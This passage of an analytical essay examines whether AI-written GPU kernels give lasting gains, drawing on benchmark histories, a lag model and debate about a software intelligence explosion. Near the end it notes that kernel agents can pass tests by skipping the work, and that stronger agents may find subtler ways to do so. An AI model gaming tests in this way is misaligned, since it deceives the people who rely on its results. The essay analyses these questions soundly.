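A level effect that arrives gradually can look like faster growth for several years. If the time constant halves with each chip, from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, useful speed grows 2.24-fold, 2.14-fold and 2.07-fold in successive generations. Someone with data on only the first two or three chips might conclude that growth had permanently accelerated.

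### What would change the growth rate

Utilization has a ceiling, which limits what tuning can do for growth. After *n* generations, useful speed has risen by

$$2^n \times \frac{u_n}{u_0}$$

Even if utilization went from 40% to 100%, the second factor would be only 2.5. Spread over ten generations, that adds less than 10% per generation, and less still over a longer period.

Better final tuning therefore also has a level effect. If utilization approached 90% instead of 80%, with a time constant of one month, it would average 88%, giving 12% more useful computation. Perfect kernels on release day would give 1.59 times as much useful computation as the 12-month case, equivalent to being about 16 months ahead.

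Tuning can restart when a new chip is released or when a new AI model needs different kernels. More frequent releases make fast tuning more valuable. The average depends only on the ratio of the time constant to the interval between restarts, so halving both leaves it unchanged.

| Months between restarts | Average with 12-month constant | Average with 1-month constant | Gain from fast tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
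| 60 | 72% | 79% | 1.10 |
| 24 | 63% | 78% | 1.25 |
| 12 | 55% | 77% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 45% | 67% | 1.51 |

If a chip runs the same software for five years, the lag matters little because the chip is well tuned for most of that time. If tuning has to start over for new models every three months, the interval in Dylan Patel's example, slow tuners never get far above 40% utilization. But more frequent restarts lower utilization in both columns, and agents limit that loss without making the total grow faster.

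A gap that widens at each launch has a similar result. Suppose utilization on release day falls from 40% on one chip to 30%, 20% and 10% on the next three. The gain from fast tuning then rises from 1.25 to 1.33, 1.43 and 1.55, because the slow tuners fall further behind and not because the gains compound. The fast tuners' speed still grows slightly less than twofold per chip.

The gap between a chip's peak speed and its useful speed could also widen indefinitely. If each new chip doubled peak speed but halved release-day utilization, useful speed would never rise without tuning. Agents that closed the gap each time would then raise the growth rate of useful speed, but only to the hardware's own growth rate.

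Useful speed can exceed that rate only if the limit itself grows faster. It would if chips still doubled in speed each generation but arrived every 12 months, though chipmakers would be responsible for that gain unless better kernels helped them release chips sooner. New algorithms could also raise the limit faster. If agents cut the necessary operations by 10% in every generation, useful speed would grow 2.22-fold per chip generation and double every 21 months instead of every 24. This would last only as long as agents kept finding new savings, and the attention results suggest that exact reformulations become scarce.

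The 24-month doubling is also a simplification. Going by the trends in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a 25% gain is worth about 5.5 months of progress in 16-bit arithmetic but about 13 months in memory bandwidth, so it saves a longer wait for memory-bound work. The paper also criticizes "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress, for counting the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers as ordinary speed growth, which nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

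### How performance rises after release

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives the longest history for Hopper. Patel and Nishball trained a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, BF16 utilization rose from 34% to 54%, and training became 57% faster. FP8 utilization rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. Patel and Nishball credit better fused kernels and communication code that occupies fewer SMs, among other changes. Training speed for a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

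The curve flattens, but later than the lag model predicts. In January 2024, the H100 had been in wide use for 8 to 12 months, a range that reflects Patel and Nishball's inconsistent dates for the start of mass deployment. With a 12-month time constant, the lag model predicts a rise of 14 to 21% over the following year, but the actual rise was about three times as large. Perhaps progress starts slowly, while engineers learn the chip, and speeds up once they have good designs to build on.

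The final level was also well below 80%, because a whole training run includes communication and other delays. Replacing 40% and 80% in the model with 34% and 54% reduces the benefit of fast tuning from 25% to 17%, or about 5.5 months. The true benefit could be higher, since utilization was probably lower than 34% when the H100 first shipped.

Blackwell's training speed was still rising in June 2026. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives a speed of 1,088 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 in November 2025. According to NVIDIA, the speed rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in the three months to June, a gain of 27%, compared with 19% over the preceding months. Utilization rose over the whole period from roughly 22% to 33% of an FP8 peak of about 5 PFLOP/s.

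NVIDIA also estimates how much each change contributed to the recent improvement:

| Change | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|
| Fused kernels, and running each training step without waiting for the CPU | over 8% |
| Faster kernels for routing tokens to experts and rearranging them | 5% |
| Hiding communication behind arithmetic | 8% |
| Dividing the layers more evenly among GPUs | 4% |

These estimates multiply to 1.27, which matches the total. NVIDIA also moved attention to 8-bit numbers but gives no separate figure for that change, so the estimates must overlap a little. The first two rows account for about half of the improvement, and part of the first row comes from removing the CPU, not from better kernels. If better kernels accounted for half of the gain on the H100 too, the 17% benefit of fast tuning would shrink to about 8% for an agent that worked only on kernels.

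Inference shows larger gains, and a wider spread. NVIDIA and its partners submitted results for the same GB300 systems to two rounds of MLPerf six months apart. The server test sends requests over time and limits how long each may take, while the offline test supplies them all at once. NVIDIA reports these speeds per GPU:

| Model and test | Earlier round, tokens/s | April 2026, tokens/s | Gain |
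|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

The 2.77-fold gain is larger than the twofold gain possible for a chip that starts at 40% of peak and ends at 80%. Kernels were again only part of the cause. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA lists better balancing of requests among GPUs as well as faster and fewer kernels. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports further software gains of up to 1.6-fold in the next round, in September 2026. Some users gained much less. The cloud company Lambda reports a 9% improvement from updating the software on its B200s.

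SemiAnalysis's public benchmark compares old and new chips. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found no change in performance over four months for DeepSeek-R1 on a single H200 server running NVIDIA's software. They explain that it was already close to its theoretical peak. Over the same period, the B200's throughput with SGLang doubled at some response speeds, and the GB200's maximum throughput rose by 20% in little more than a month. The lag model predicts this pattern of large gains on newer chips and almost none on older ones. But on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both generations kept getting faster with new versions of vLLM.

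The starting software affects the size of these gains as much as the age of the chip does. On the GB300, NVIDIA reports that six months of work made DeepSeek-V3 training 1.5 times as fast with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's own training library, about six times as fast with PyTorch's TorchTitan, and nearly ten times as fast with Google's JAX. But JAX finished at 1,025 TFLOP/s, which was still slower than Megatron Core at the start. Switching from JAX to Megatron Core in November would have immediately given a larger speedup than six months of work on JAX did.

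Gains on AMD's chips have followed the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* lists a gain of up to 19-fold in three months for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the MI355X, from three sets of new kernels and spreading the model over fewer GPUs. Throughput on Kimi K2.5 rose 7.7-fold in 25 days after developers corrected how vLLM chose its attention kernel.

### Has the lag become shorter?

Agents probably had little to do with Hopper's improvement in 2024. In a 2025 Hot Chips talk, *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, Dao reported that language models could write correct and fast kernels for simple elementwise and reduction operations. Their harder memory-bound kernels, and their compute-bound kernels that use Tensor Cores, were still incorrect. Human engineers therefore almost certainly wrote the matrix and attention kernels behind the H100's gains.

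Comparing Hopper in 2024 with Blackwell in 2026 gives a rough before-and-after test. The H100's BF16 training speed rose by about 4% a month during 2024, and the GB300's by about 6% a month from November 2025 to June 2026. Faster tuning could explain the difference, but so could the GB300's lower starting utilization and its use of a mixture-of-experts model, which gave engineers more communication to hide. NVIDIA thanks dozens of engineers for its MLPerf and training results and does not mention kernel agents, though its engineers may well have used them.

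The delay between a new GPU and an attention kernel optimized for it seems to have shortened before agents could help. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, and FlashAttention-3 followed 28 months later. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024, and Dao was already presenting FlashAttention-4 17 months later, in August 2025. In the same talk, he rated model-written Tensor Core kernels as incorrect. Experience with the H100 may explain some of the difference in delay.

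Better programming tools may explain more of it. FlashAttention-4 uses CuTe DSL, which lets engineers control the chip's details from Python, and so do the fused kernels behind NVIDIA's recent training gains. Dao estimates how much performance each tool can reach, and how long a programmer needs to learn it:

| Tool | Memory-bound kernels | Compute-bound kernels | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
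| PyTorch's compiler | about 90% | about 70–80% | hours to days |
| Triton | about 90% | about 80–90% | days to weeks |
| CuTe DSL | 100% | 100% | weeks to months |

An agent that already knew CuTe DSL would save its user those months of learning. This could shorten the lag most at companies without kernel experts, but the histories above mostly cover NVIDIA, AMD and the developers of major serving programs.

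Many of the fastest improvements also came from changes other than kernel tuning. In two months, NVIDIA cut the cost of generating text with gpt-oss-120b at one response speed from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens. Speculative decoding alone tripled the same model's throughput over its history. NVIDIA also reports up to fivefold gains in four months for low-latency work on the GB200, and its listed reasons include direct memory access between GPUs and overlapping kernel launches as well as better kernels. Public benchmarks give chip companies another reason to improve quickly, because every buyer can see a slow result.

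A kernel agent can't shorten other parts of the delay. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found that no one had yet completed a large training run on the GB200's 72-GPU racks. The software was still maturing, but the copper connections between the GPUs also kept failing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Owning and running a rack cost about 1.6 times as much per GPU as an H100 system, so owners were paying for speed they couldn't yet use.

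Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will make the comparison harder. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, whereas engineers had to rewrite Hopper's for Blackwell. In the lag model, a new chip that runs at 40% of its peak on release day is barely faster than a well-tuned old one. But Rubin reached up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in its first MLPerf round. It has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth, and it started with kernels that engineers had spent more than a year improving.

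Reusing old kernels leaves new hardware features unused. Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of 8-bit values, and it can skip half of the attention scores. It also accepts wider-range UE5M3 scales, which Blackwell's Tensor Cores don't support. According to Ibarra and colleagues, engineers will have to tune and rewrite kernels to approach Rubin's limits.

If Rubin reaches high utilization sooner than Blackwell did, either kernel reuse or agents could explain it. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, should be a better test because it belongs to a new architecture family, and Ibarra and colleagues expect engineers to rewrite many kernels for it, as they did for Blackwell. If utilization climbs much faster on Feynman than it did on Blackwell, agents will be a more likely explanation.

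## Could kernel gains sustain faster AI development?

The lag model leaves out one way kernel gains might compound. Faster kernels free computing time during training, a company uses that time to train a better language model, and the better model writes faster kernels.

### A loop with shrinking returns

Suppose a first improvement speeds up training by *a* percent, and each trip around the loop returns a fraction *k* of the previous gain. Small gains roughly add up, so the total is

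$$a + ak + ak^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-k}$$

as long as *k* is below 1. Take the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time as the first gain. If *k* is 0.5, later rounds add 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10%. Once *k* reaches 1, every round adds at least as much as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

Nobody has published a measurement of *k*, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. On KernelBench, METR's agent averaged a 1.81-fold speedup with o3-mini in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a 3.33-fold speedup in Kernel-Smith's tests about a year later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares this estimate with others in a newsletter essay.

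In Agarwal and colleagues' Qwen 14B training run, the addressable fraction was 16.1%. Raising the speedup on the addressable kernels from 1.81 to 3.33 would make the whole run 4.6% faster. A sixfold gain in training efficiency therefore returns a 4.6% gain in speed:

$$k \approx \frac{\ln 1.046}{\ln 6} \approx 0.025$$

With a *k* this small, the loop adds almost nothing to the first gain. The two KernelBench tests differed, so this estimate of *k* is informative only to an order of magnitude. Companies also used more computation to train their models that year, which would make the true *k* even smaller.

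A new chip or architecture can raise *k*, because slow kernels then take up more of the running time. If slow kernels took up all of it, the same calculation would give a *k* of 0.34, and the loop would turn a 1% gain into a 1.5% gain. For *k* to reach 1, a sixfold gain in training efficiency would have to produce kernels that made whole workloads six times as fast.

### A ceiling worth eleven months

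Kernels cannot deliver a sixfold speedup to a training run at 20% of peak, Fu's figure, where the ceiling is fivefold for a given algorithm and number format. At Ho's sixfold yearly rate, algorithmic progress takes

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 6} \approx 10.8 \text{ months}$$

to achieve as much. A company that adopted perfect kernels overnight would jump about 11 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It would then stay 11 months ahead without pulling any further away.

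The answer depends heavily on what the gains are compared with. Ho's estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year across families of models. Spending is another possible comparison. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold. The last column of the table uses the 25% gain from fast tuning in the lag model.

| Yardstick | Growth per year | Time to match a fivefold gain | Time to match a 1.25-fold gain |
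|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, central estimate | 6 | 11 months | 1.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, low end | 2 | 28 months | 3.9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, high end | 50 | 5 months | 0.7 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | 14 months | 1.9 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | 18 months | 2.4 months |

A fivefold gain is a generous upper limit. The fourfold gain possible in practice equals about nine months of algorithmic progress, and better kernels could provide only part of that gain.

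### Forethought's intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study a much wider loop. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They call continued acceleration under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

Their definition of software covers almost everything except hardware, including "efficiency tweaks", so it includes kernels. A kernel improvement that let a company run twice as many copies of its AI researchers on the same chips would count as one doubling of software.

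They explain the dynamics with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

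But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. Each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total time is

$$2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.75} = 8 \text{ months}$$

This is the same kind of series as in the kernel loop, where a finite sum limits the total gain. Here the finite sum is the time taken, so the toy model fits an infinite number of doublings into eight months, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

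Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. It plays roughly the same role as *k* and has the same threshold at 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With an *r* of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

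Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software as a whole. It seems to be much lower for kernels on a single chip. In one of Amazon's case studies, a kernel ran at 5.7 times the baseline's speed about 8% of the way through the search and at 15.2 times by the end. It took about twelve times as much total search to make the kernel 2.7 times faster, which implies an *r* of about 0.4. The *r* for a typical kernel may have been lower. As a kernel approaches its speed-of-light bound, its *r* falls to zero.

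Kernel work could still contribute to a wider software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson name two main obstacles to such an explosion: fixed hardware limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new model may take months. Faster kernels ease both. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues there is a good chance that a compute shortage would not slow the explosion until its late stages.

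### What has driven software progress?

The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's own view, is more doubtful about an explosion. It attributes most software progress to two causes other than kernels: better training data, including text written by other models, and a few algorithms whose benefits grow as companies train larger models.

The main evidence for the second cause comes from experiments comparing a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

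If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few such algorithms, AI researchers with fixed hardware would find it harder to keep up the pace. The essay's author therefore expects strong compute bottlenecks, but still sees about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

On this view, faster kernels are more valuable because they let a company do more operations on the same chips. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the computation. With five times as many operations, the advantage would nearly double, but the kernels could bring that increase only once.

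Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms inflate estimates of *r* but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, which looks like a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had kept to last year's 10²⁵ operations, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Using the smaller figure lowers *r* by about a quarter. Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how far above 1 the original estimate was.

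In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

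Kaplan's figures also show how much a model's capabilities can change after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, can account for gains like these.

Kernel improvements cannot explain a low operation count. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 B200s in BF16 lasts 257 days at 20% of peak. Kernels that doubled utilization would cut that to 129 days, but the run would still take 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore evidence of a large source of progress other than faster kernels. Ho's sixfold estimate also measures training computation, so kernel gains would come on top of it.

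Anthropic has not said what utilization it reaches. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) lowered their guess from 60–70% to perhaps 40% after the disclosure. If 40% is right, perfect kernels could give Anthropic at most a 2.5-fold gain, equivalent to about six months at Ho's rate.

### Kernels as an enabler

The best argument for recurring gains is that well-tuned kernels let researchers use new chips, number formats and architectures sooner, and make every experiment cheaper. This doesn't require kernels to improve themselves. Researchers might also give a proper trial to designs they would otherwise have dropped for lack of fast code. Reinforcement learning could benefit too, because much of its running time goes to generating text, and GPUs often run far below their limits during this step.

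A model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, helps to estimate what cheaper experiments are worth. She assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment computing}}$$

Faster kernels increase the second factor. In this model, a 25% gain in useful computation, as in the lag model, would speed up discovery by 12%, and the full fivefold gain would make it 2.2 times as fast.

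Cotra assumes that each new algorithmic improvement takes more work to find than the last. Under that assumption, a single jump in kernel speed would make a company's algorithms improve faster only for a while. The company would find the easy ideas sooner and reach the hard ones sooner, and its rate of discovery would then fall back unless labor or experiment computing kept growing faster than before. It would still have better algorithms than it would have had without the jump.

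There is evidence that AI has started to speed up AI development more widely. According to Cotra, METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. METR also judged that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra calculates that for AI to cause this speedup, it would have to make the researchers' labor about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. She argues that progress could compound very quickly if AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build it.

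Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic may have had the same one-time speedup a year later. Neither account isolates how much kernels contributed.

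Agents could have a more lasting effect by helping to design the chips themselves. Google DeepMind reports that engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve when designing the next generation of TPUs, and that one of its circuits went into the chip. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months.

Suppose such help let a chipmaker double peak speed every 21 months instead of every 24. Its lead over the old schedule would pass the lag model's fixed 25% after four and a half years, reach 35% after six, and keep growing. Google has not said that AlphaEvolve shortened its schedule, and this gain would come from chip design rather than kernels.

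### What faster code can't speed up

The supply of chips limits how much a company can train. Jaime Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips needed to produce it. Kernel improvements work like extra chips, so a shortage makes them more valuable. But if demand doubled relative to supply every year, a fivefold gain would cover the shortfall for only 2.3 years.

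Release cycles limit how often the loop can repeat. A faster kernel can help train the next model, but that model can't write kernels until its training is far enough along. At the higher estimate of *k*, 0.34, the first gain and the next two rounds provide 96% of the total gain. Training models more often would deliver the gains sooner but wouldn't make them larger. New chips come out less often than new models, and kernel agents can't speed up chip manufacturing.

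Measuring kernels takes time that a smarter model can't eliminate. Model calls took 21% of the time in Hari and colleagues' run, so an infinitely fast model would have made that search only 1.27 times as fast. A better model could propose fewer bad kernels, and a company could test more of them in parallel, but each test needs time on the same scarce chips. Someone also has to catch kernels that pass the tests by skipping the work, and stronger agents may find less obvious ways to skip it.

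### What each view predicts

If Dettmers is right that chipmakers have no big features left to add, each new chip should differ less from the last. Old kernels would then carry over, as Blackwell's do to Rubin, and agents would have less to improve at each launch. If the gains recur, a redesigned chip such as Feynman should again run well below its limits at launch, and companies with good agents should close most of the gap in weeks instead of a year.

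| | Gains run out | Gains recur | Gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels for current chips and models | Little left to gain after a long search | The same | The same |
| The next redesigned chip | Existing kernels and vendor libraries soon get close to its limit | Starts well below its limit, and agents close the gap quickly | Agents close the gap and also help the following chip arrive sooner |
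| New model architectures | Most reuse operations that already have fast kernels | Each brings slow code, especially on less popular chips | Cheaper experiments also produce better architectures faster |
| Useful speed per chip generation | Grows about as fast as peak speed | Grows about as fast as peak speed, from a higher level | Keeps growing faster than peak speed |

If kernel gains recur, companies that stop tuning should fall behind at the next big change in hardware or architecture, by up to about 25% under the lag model's assumptions. They should lose very little by stopping if the gains have run out.

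The lag model showed that recurring gains can look like compounding ones while utilization is still rising. DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300 ran at about 33% of peak in June 2026, so its utilization can at most triple. If training kept getting faster after utilization levelled off, and chips had not improved, the gains would have to come from better algorithms or number formats.
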